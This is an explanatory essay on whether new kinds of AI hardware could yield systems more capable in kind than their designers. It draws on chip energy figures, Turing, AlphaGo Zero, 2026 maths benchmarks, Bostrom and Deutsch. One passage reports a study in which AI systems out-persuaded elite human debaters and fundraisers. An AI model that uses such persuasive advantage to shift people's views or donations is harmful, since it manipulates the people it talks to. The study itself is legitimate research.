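# Whether new kinds of hardware could make AI systems more capable in kind than their designers

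## The question and the terms it uses

Almost all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on a few closely related kinds of digital chip. Some engineers and researchers think that these chips hold AI back, and that machines built on other physical principles, especially machines that learn by changing their own physical structure, could surpass human intelligence in kind. A difference in kind is a difference in what a system can do at all, rather than in how fast, cheaply or often it does it. Others reply that a system's abilities come from its data, its algorithms and the amount of computation it uses, so a new chip would only make the same systems cheaper or faster.

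### Neural networks and how they learn

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Computing a whole layer means multiplying a table of weights by a list of inputs, and such matrix multiplications make up most of the computation. The weights hold what the network has learned. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress, uses the slightly broader term "parameters" for all the learned numbers in a model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites reports that the largest current models have a trillion parameters or more, though the developers do not publish exact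 sizes.

Training is the process that sets the weights. A large language model starts with random ones. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and measures the error, L. Backpropagation, the standard method, then works backwards through the layers and computes for every weight how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

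new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished network to answer questions or do tasks, and the weights normally stay frozen while it happens.

Learning in hardware means that the physical device changes its own stored weights, without a separate program computing the changes. On ordinary chips, such a program computes the changes and writes the new weights into memory.

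Engineers measure all this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, this is 6 × N × D for N parameters and D training tokens, because making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token and backpropagation takes about four more. Patel and Singh apply the rule to Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and get 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³.

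The usual chip for this work is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many calculations at once and so suits matrix multiplication. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a more specialized design for the same purpose. Both are conventional digital hardware, meaning chips that compute with binary numbers and keep most of their memory separate from the arithmetic units. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of AI chip revenue.

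### Why moving data costs energy

The separation of memory from arithmetic goes back to the von Neumann architecture. Even a simple operation requires fetching data from memory, processing it in another unit and writing the result back (World Economic Forum, 2026). This arrangement lets one processor run any program on any data. Memory and logic are also separated because dense memory and fast logic need different fabrication processes, and because large models do not fit next to the arithmetic units. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recount how the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to keep everything in fast on-chip memory. Language models soon became too large for that memory, and both companies had to add external memory.

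Sending a bit takes energy because the circuit must charge or discharge a wire. The energy required is E = ½CV², where V is the voltage swing and C is the wire's capacitance, its capacity to hold charge. Capacitance grows with length, so sending a bit twice as far takes at least twice as much energy. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, add that long wires need repeaters and other circuits to keep the signal clean, so in practice the energy rises as distance raised to some power between 1 and 3.

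By their figures for recent chips, one 32-bit arithmetic operation uses about 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one access to ordinary memory outside the chip uses about 1,300, roughly a thousand times as much. This ratio slightly overstates the gap, because that access delivers 64 bits, enough for two 32-bit numbers, and because AI chips mostly use a more expensive kind of memory that needs only 250 to 450 picojoules. Even so, the gap is more than a hundredfold. It has also widened. Between two generations of chip technology, the energy used by a 32-bit arithmetic operation fell about threefold, while the energy used by an access to ordinary memory stayed the same.

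A worked example in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) applies this to a language model. Its seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce one token. At 20 picojoules per bit, the reading alone uses 2.24 joules. The arithmetic for that token, about 14 billion operations, would use around 0.02 joules at Lee and Bruck's rate.

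That example has the model serving one user, however, and the assumption matters a good deal. A server that handles a hundred requests together can fetch each weight once and use it a hundred times. Engineers express this with the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

A chip's speed is limited by its arithmetic units when it does many operations with each byte it reads from memory, and by how fast memory can supply data when it does few. Training is often limited by arithmetic because it processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight heavily, and so is reading a user's prompt. Generating an answer one token at a time is limited by memory. Batching requests only partly helps, because the model also keeps a growing store of intermediate results for each conversation and has to reread it at every step. For Llama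 3 8B, a smaller model from Meta, this store would reach 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than the 16 gigabytes of weights.

So the memory bottleneck is tighter during inference, when people use a model, than during training, when it acquires its abilities. This weakens the argument that memory limits how intelligent AI can get because it is the bottleneck. The argument still partly holds, since many current models improve their answers by first generating long chains of reasoning, which happens at inference. The bottleneck also isn't going away by itself. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

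### What counts as a new hardware paradigm

A hardware paradigm is a way of computing that differs in its physical principle, and not just in the speed or size of its parts. A GPU with smaller transistors or faster memory stays within the old one. The researchers behind *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025) describe the change they want as dropping the von Neumann model and bringing the computation to the data, and they propose to explore light-based chips for it. Six families of machine come up most often:

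- Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, and many of them communicate in brief spikes.
- Analog in-memory machines store each weight as a physical quantity and compute with it on the spot; IBM's Fusion chip does so with phase-change memory, according to IBM Research's *The hardware behind analog AI*.
- Photonic machines carry out matrix operations with light; Lumai (2026), which develops them, advertises energy savings of up to 90%.
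- Thermodynamic machines use the random thermal jitter of their own circuits, which other computers suppress, to produce the random samples that some AI methods need.
- Superconducting machines run cold enough for electrical resistance to vanish, and one design, the superconducting optoelectronic network (SOEN), also sends its signals as single photons.
- Quantum computers hold information in quantum states that can combine 0 and 1, which for certain problems permits much faster methods than any known digital one.

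SOENs are easy to confuse with quantum computers because the two share many components, but SOENs use them for classical, analog computation, as their developers explain in I-Connect007's *Great Sky Unveils Brain-like Computing Architecture*.

The families also overlap, and some hardware with a new name uses the same physics as ordinary chips. Several well-known neuromorphic chips, including Intel's Loihi 2, are digital and arrange ordinary binary circuits in a brain-like way. A brain-like chip also does not necessarily learn. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, point out that for most neuromorphic processors, developers still train the model on GPUs or other classical hardware and then copy the result to the chip.

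### The hardware argument

The case for new hardware is usually made in pieces, by people who each care about one machine. Put together, it has four premises.

1. Conventional digital hardware limits what AI can become.
2. Some new kind of hardware removes that limit.
3. Removing the limit gives a difference in kind, and not only lower cost.
4. Engineers can build such hardware at the necessary scale.

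If all four hold, new hardware could give AI systems abilities that conventional chips cannot. It would not follow that those abilities exceed the designers' own in kind, because a machine could differ in kind from today's AI and still fall short of a person.

The fullest recent statement comes from Jeff Shainline, a former researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology who now runs Great Sky, a start-up that builds SOENs. He therefore has a commercial stake in the answer. His version of premise 1 is a mismatch. In Shainline (2021), in *A Focused Research Organization for Superconducting Optoelectronic Intelligence*, digital hardware is "poorly matched" to what synapses do, and Shainline (2026), in *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI*, traces high power use and weak video understanding to the same cause. Lee and Bruck reach a similar worry from the energy figures,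 and warn that AI's growth may be "capped not by algorithms but by physics". (Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer whose products include chips that compute inside the memory.)

"Limits" here can mean that digital hardware makes AI expensive or that there are things such hardware cannot compute. The energy figures show only the first. High cost limits AI's abilities only if further ability needs more computation than anyone can pay for.

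Premise 2 looks plausible in outline, since putting memory beside the arithmetic circuits shortens the wires, but the results so far are uneven. The company UPMEM reported a 20-fold gain in power efficiency for memory chips with built-in processors, but Lee and Bruck also cite tests on the real hardware in which energy use fell by 11 to 20% for some database operations and rose by 58% for others. Digital neuromorphic chips face a related trade-off. Small memories close to the circuits save energy but take up a lot of area, while dense ones can use 10 to 100 times more energy per access, so according to *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026), these chips have replaced the old memory wall with a new one. Hardware with different physics might avoid the trade-off. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I* (2018) claimed only that different physics "may be advantageous" because communication is so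 central to neural computing.

The argument depends on premise 3, which has the least direct support. Without it, the other three premises describe only a cheaper computer. Shainline expects "much more powerful AI" from brain-inspired designs, but the gains he quantifies are in cost, speed and power, such as a projected 300-fold cut in the cost per token. The company's pitch to Semafor was likewise about faster video processing and lower energy use. An announcement from AIP Publishing comes closer to supporting the premise, describing artificial cognitive systems of "scale and functionality beyond" what light or electronics could achieve alone. But a system can have more functions than a purely optical or purely electronic one without having any that a large enough digital computer lacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster, minds that are collective and minds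 that are better in quality, so a system could be more capable without being different in kind.

On premise 4, Shainline's *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2021) sketched systems "potentially at the scale of the human brain and beyond". The reprogrammable chip he described in 2026 has 1,008 parameters, while the target in his road map is a trillion, about a billion times as many. Patel and Singh consider neuromorphic and photonic hardware in general promising but not ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

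### The rival claim

The opposing view is that data, algorithms and compute decide what an AI system can do, and that the kind of chip matters only through them. A better chip lets developers buy more FLOP for the same money, or run an algorithm that was too slow before. This fits the standard account of recent progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, surveyed the evidence with more than 100 experts. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, attributes the advances to growing compute, improved algorithms and larger and better datasets, with the biggest training runs of 2025 likely above 10²⁶ FLOP, over 300 times GPT-3's total. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute, have no term for the type of chip. This doesn't prove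 that the chip is irrelevant, since nearly all the evidence comes from one family of hardware. Even a 300-fold fall in the cost of compute would be consistent with the opposing view, because it would count as more compute. The view would be wrong if an ability appeared on new hardware that no conventional machine could reproduce with the same data, using any algorithm and any amount of compute.

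## Whether a machine can exceed the people who build it

A machine could be "more capable than its designers" by outperforming the particular people who built it, the best human experts, or all of humanity working together with its accumulated knowledge. Outperforming the builders may be easy. The first pocket calculators did long division faster than the engineers who made them. Outperforming humanity as a whole is hard to test, because nobody can give everyone the same exam. The closest substitute is a problem that people have tried and failed to solve.

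### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

An old argument that machines cannot exceed their makers goes back to the mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If she was right, the knowledge of the people giving the orders limits what a machine can do.

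Lovelace's own claim was narrower than the objection now named after her. She wanted to prevent exaggerated expectations of the Analytical Engine, and she denied that it could come up with anything new, but she thought it could outdo people at calculation. Her example was the motion of the moon, where three astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only about a third of some 295 coefficients.

A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had seen no machine that could think for itself, but that this did not mean the Analytical Engine lacked the capacity. The Engine was universal, meaning that with enough memory and speed it could run a program that imitates any other digital machine. So if some digital machine can learn, the Engine could have imitated it. The argument assumes that some digital machine can learn, but it does not depend on how the machine is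 physically built.

Turing disputed the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He thought it rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still be unable to predict what it will do.

Turing's main answer was learning. Instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, he proposed writing a simple "child" program and then teaching it. This seems paradoxical because a computer's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing resolved the paradox by separating the fixed rules that govern how the machine learns from the temporary rules it picks up along the way. In a modern neural network, the training program corresponds to the fixed rules and the weights to the temporary ones. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant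 of quite what is going on inside".

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments of his own, only replies to other people's. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming rather than hardware, and noted that the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

### How learning separates the builder's skill from the machine's

Arthur Samuel of IBM supplied some of the missing evidence with a program that played checkers (draughts). Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, and could do so in 8 to 10 hours of playing time. He used an IBM 704, an ordinary digital computer of the period. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum:

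score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each c is a coefficient the program can change. After a move, the program compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the two differed, the first estimate was probably off, and the program shifted its coefficients towards the features that would have predicted the later score. It also dropped features that proved useless and tried others from a reserve list. One copy of the program, Alpha, learned this way while playing against a second copy, Beta, whose formula stayed fixed during a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its formula.

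Samuel did not know the right coefficients, or even which of them should be negative, so he could not have ordered the machine to play as it ended up playing. But the results were modest. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program partway through a 28-game series found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "better-than-average". It still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel cautioned that he had run too few games to show that the method was stable. The program was also limited in the way Lovelace's objection predicts, because it could only weigh features that Samuel had thought of. He left out some concepts that checkers experts used because he had tried and failed to define them.

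DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, removed that ceiling for the board game Go in 2017. Its program AlphaGo Zero received the rules and the positions of the stones, with no list of features and no human games. A neural network looks at a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore the likely continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays itself to the end of the game, records the winner z as +1 or −1, and adjusts its weights θ to reduce

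loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. The term with π and p brings the network's move choices closer to those of the search, and the remaining term keeps the weights small. None of the terms uses human play. As the network improves, the search that produces its training targets also improves.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The builders knew Go, and one co-author, Fan Hui, was the European champion whom an earlier version had beaten. But none of them could have written down how to play at this level.

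A side experiment gives the best evidence that the machine's skill did not come from people. The team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A longer, 40-day run produced a version that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

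In Go, AlphaGo Zero comes close to exceeding humanity as a whole. The best human players have absorbed what thousands of years of players worked out, but AlphaGo Zero came to choose some corner sequences that nobody had known. It ran on conventional hardware, playing its matches on one machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gain in strength mainly to the change of algorithm.

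Go is unusually well suited to this method, however, because its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with a clear winner. The builders do not need to know how to win, but the method requires a reliable way to determine whether the machine has won, and few human activities provide one as clear.

### How systems compare with human experts in 2026

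Mathematics comes closer than most fields to showing that a machine can exceed the people who build it. FrontierMath Tier 4, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, began as 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that the problems can take experts weeks to solve and that the record score was 13%, by GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's 2026 flagship model.

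OpenAI also paid for the test, which is a reason for suspicion. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* disclosed that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4 set, along with their solutions. That access does not seem to have helped much. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though the difference is not statistically significant on so few problems. A model can hardly reach 98% without also solving the hidden problems.

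Because the problems come from different branches of mathematics, probably no single mathematician could match this score in reasonable time. But the test has an answer key, so someone had already solved each problem. Tier 4 can therefore show that a machine exceeds individual experts in breadth, but not that it exceeds mathematicians collectively.

For that comparison, Epoch has another test, built from questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) started with 652 questions that were still open, and Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems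 (3%).

Solving two of the 68 problems is a low score but a remarkable one, because nobody had solved those two before. The models could not have copied the answers, because their training knowledge extends no later than June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared (Epoch AI, 2026). By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 had been solved, including solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

OpenAI's own demonstrations look stronger. On August 1 it announced that Astra had solved ten open problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade (The Decoder, *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra by dropping ten previously unsolved*). Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically" how mathematicians do research. The proofs came with Lean certificates. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that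 these show whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches the original question or whether the result matters, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. Caution is also warranted because an OpenAI vice president mistakenly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The bigger problem is selection, because a company that announces its successes does not have to say how many problems its model tried, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance.

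Machines now sometimes solve problems that no person had been able to solve, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats this as settled by July 2026. That is still a long way from outperforming mathematicians collectively, who also decide which questions are worth asking.

Persuasion is a very different skill. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had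 about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The AI systems won. The debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly and still lost. What closed the gap was slowing the AI down. Hackenburg and colleagues held it to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before replying:

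| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When the AI was slowed to human pace, it and the coached debaters did equally well. This is likely because it made fewer factual claims, 12 per conversation compared with about 37 when unrestricted. The accuracy of the claims mattered little.

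In a fourth experiment, the team asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. When the team surveyed participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The setting favoured the AI, because everything happened in writing between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. Friends, or good speakers talking in person, might do better.

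Results are weaker where nobody can check success automatically. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the agents could not check the quality of their research as they could have checked a won game or a Lean certificate.

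All these systems were almost certainly trained on conventional hardware, though AI companies rarely publish a full list of the chips behind a model. OpenAI attributes Astra to its work on training methods. No rival technology could have trained these systems, since the reprogrammable SOEN chip that Shainline described this year holds only about a thousand parameters.

### Who counts as a designer

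A machine's designers used to be people, but machines now do some of the design work. Turing expected machines to help write their own programs, and something similar has happened with chips. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described a Google program that learned by trial and error where to place the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. In under six hours, it produced layouts that the researchers rated as good as or better than those of human engineers, and Google used it for a generation of its TPUs. Other chip researchers dispute that the program beats older layout software.

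If such a program counts as one of the designers, then a new AI system has to outdo earlier AI systems as well as people to exceed its designers. New systems often outdo earlier ones, as when AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, but that doesn't show whether they exceed people. It seems better to keep "designers" for the people, who in this case still chose the chip's purpose and what counted as a good layout.

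On that reading, ordinary digital computers have been exceeding their designers in one domain after another since Samuel's checkers program, so new hardware is not needed for this purpose alone. Advocates of new hardware still have to establish the difference in kind, and the evidence from conventional machines is harder to interpret on that point. The AI persuaders lost their lead once they had to write at human speed, so their advantage looks like one of quantity. AlphaGo Zero's play may differ in kind, since Silver and colleagues suggested that its strategy was "qualitatively different" from human play, but people may still be able to find or follow a strategy unlike any they have tried.

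## What a difference in kind would be

Much of the vocabulary for minds that exceed ours comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Bostrom means only quality superintelligence to be a difference in kind.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In theory, a person who had a thousand years could do the same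 work.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system across many general fields. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that it does best on work that can be divided into parts. It improves when it gains members or organizes them better.

A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The reading-group guide explains this as being able to do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) shortens it to "does what humans can't". Bostrom supports the idea by analogy. Humans can do things that other animals can't, and some people lack one mental ability, such as recognizing a tune, but otherwise function normally.

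Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, since a very fast mind could work out how to build a better one. He therefore distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it can do through the minds it builds. A claim that machines exceed people in kind has to concern direct reach, because otherwise people could match any machine by building it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the same problem by requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with only the technology of 2010.

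One reader complained in an online discussion that Bostrom's definition of quality is circular because it explains quality by "qualitatively smarter", and the complaint seems fair. The reader preferred to define quality as the ability to solve problems of vastly higher complexity, which is an improvement only if someone specifies which kind of complexity counts.

Another way out of the circle is to measure intelligence without mentioning quality. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, describes a score, Υ, that he developed with Shane Legg:

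Υ(agent) = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every task a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Worms, dogs, people and superintelligences all get a number between 0 and 1. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, adopt this scale informally and treat intelligence as a continuum.

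A continuous scale doesn't divide agents into kinds, but a smooth score can hide an abrupt change in what an agent can do. Hutter himself suggests that a tiny lead on the scale might decide which of two advanced agents survives. Averaging over every conceivable task can also give odd rankings. *Human ≠ AGI* pointed out that the AI of 2020 might already count as smarter than any human by such an average.

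Bostrom had doubts about the boundary long before he wrote the book. In *Re*, a reply on an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) first argued for a difference in quality on the grounds that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equivalent to a human one. He then weakened this case considerably by arguing that if a superintelligence is computable, people could in principle simulate it step by step, and so do everything it does given enough time and resources. Even so, he thought a very large difference in degree might count as a difference in kind. A superintelligence's processing power might be so superior, and might lead it so quickly to better concepts and methods, that calling it qualitatively superior could be the "least misleading" description.

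### The advantages of digital hardware

The book lists five hardware advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list, which comes to this:

| Advantage | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic elements | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
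| Internal communication | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Number of elements | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, which have to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse or more |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory; by one estimate, a billion bits in the long term | Potentially far more of both |
| Reliability, lifespan and senses | Noisy neurons, fatigue after hours, decay after decades | More reliable parts, no fatigue, room for millions of sensors |

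Neurons are so slow that a brain can perform no more than about a hundred sequential steps within a second. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. For any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain must be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

These are all advantages of ordinary digital computers over brains. The table doesn't cover what superconducting or light-based machines could do that digital ones can't, so it supports the claim that machines can exceed people, but not premise 3 of the hardware argument, that new hardware brings a difference in kind. If anything, it suggests that conventional chips already have a lot of room to exceed people.

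Most of the entries are also quantities. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory could lead to a difference in quality, because a mind that could hold much more at once might grasp intuitively what people can only work through by laborious calculation. He suggests that software could have a similar effect. Seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, and a digital mind could have comparable machinery for engineering or business strategy.

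More capacity might not help with concepts, though. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need such abstractions, or might form very different ones. But training on human writing seems to give machines at least some human abstractions.

### Deutsch's argument that no such difference exists

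David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, denies that any mind could surpass us in the way we surpass ants. His argument, which he gave to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*, has four premises.

1. Brains are universal, as computers are. Apart from limits of speed and memory, a brain can run any program.
2. People can remove those limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
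3. Specialized hardware adds no new kind of thought. Suppose mathematical insight, or love, depends on a special part of the brain. That part still works by sending signals and adjusting chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it.
4. Whatever differences remain are differences in knowledge, which people can acquire.

If the premises hold, humans and human-level AI can understand the same concepts. Deutsch was arguing against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch answers that computers can make up for any shortage of speed or memory, as pencil and paper always have. He says that claiming a deeper inability means claiming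 that the world cannot be explained, which he considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

The third premise applies to new hardware. If a digital computer can simulate a superconducting network, then the simulation can think anything the network can, even if more slowly.

One objection to the first two premises is that brains are finite. A universal computer in the strict sense has unlimited memory, and people have neither that nor unlimited time. Deutsch grants that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe. One participant in the online discussion argues that a limit on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain, and is therefore a limit in kind. People can always make more memory outside their heads, but a filing cabinet doesn't work like a brain's own memory, and Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.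 Another participant said that even if he built a gigantic computer that simulated a human being perfectly, he still wouldn't understand the human being. He thought that if engineers slowly and seamlessly enlarged his brain, a future version of him might come to understand anything, but perhaps could not explain it to his present self.

The inference from being able to compute something to being able to explain it is weaker still. The Ackermann function is a short rule that anyone can follow with a pencil, but its values grow so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. As one participant noted, a person with endless paper and time could work out A(5, 5) without understanding the result in any ordinary sense. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who doesn't know Chinese gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following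 written rules.

In his book, Deutsch treats universal explaining as separate from universal computing, and only tentatively concludes that humans acquired the ability to explain in a single jump. This answers the objection that he confuses the two abilities, but it also means that the mathematics of computers no longer supports his conclusion. Turing proved that one machine can run every program, but nobody has proved that one mind can discover or grasp every explanation, and we would have trouble noticing an explanation that we were unable to think of.

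Universality concerns computability, which is whether a machine can ever finish a task. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed grow as the task gets larger. Two machines can be equal in computability even if one finishes a task in hours and the other takes billions of years. Deutsch's argument is about computability, but many claims about superior machines are about complexity.

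### Four tests

"In kind" becomes less vague if we ask for something that could, at least in principle, turn out to be false. A machine might differ in kind because it passes one of these tests:

- **New functions:** it computes something that no existing machine could compute, however long it ran.
- **Feasibility:** it solves in an affordable time what was previously out of reach.
- **Concepts:** it forms concepts that people can't learn, even with good teaching and a lifetime of study.
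- **Checking:** it explains results that people can't check.

#### New functions

Requiring a system to compute functions that its designers cannot is a strict test for a difference in kind. A person with a rule book, a pencil, and enough paper and time can carry out any program that a digital computer can, so even the largest AI model on digital chips would fail the test. New hardware would pass only if its physics let it compute something that no digital machine can.

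Chimpanzees and humans do seem to differ here, since nobody has taught a chimpanzee to follow arbitrary written instructions. Deutsch thinks the difference lies in the program rather than the hardware, and guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could install a human mind in its brain. Either way, a species can become able to execute any program only once. It may be possible for something to stand as far above humans as humans stand above apes, but not for this reason, unless some machine can go beyond universal computing.

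#### Feasibility

Whether more speed makes a problem feasible depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a committee is choosing which of n projects to fund, and a computer finds the best selection by trying every combination. Each project can be funded or not, which doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2ⁿ to try. The work grows much more slowly for some other problems, such as solving n linear equations, which takes roughly n³ steps by the standard method.

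Now give a computer that performs a billion steps a second one day to work, and then make it a million times faster:

| Steps needed | Largest n in one day | Largest n after a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | About 44,000 | About 4.4 million |
| 2^√n | About 2,100 | About 4,400 |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 66 |

On a computer a million times faster, the cubic method can handle a problem 100 times larger, because 100³ is a million. The exhaustive search can handle only 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is also about a million. To handle 100 more choices, it would need a computer about 10³⁰ times faster than the original.

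A better algorithm can make a large problem practical to solve when a faster chip can't. If somebody found a cubic method for the committee's problem, 66 projects would take fewer than 300,000 steps, and the original slow computer would finish in under a millisecond. So on problems that call for exhaustive search, hardware that only multiplies speed is a poor candidate for a difference in kind, and hardware that allowed an algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly would be a much better one.

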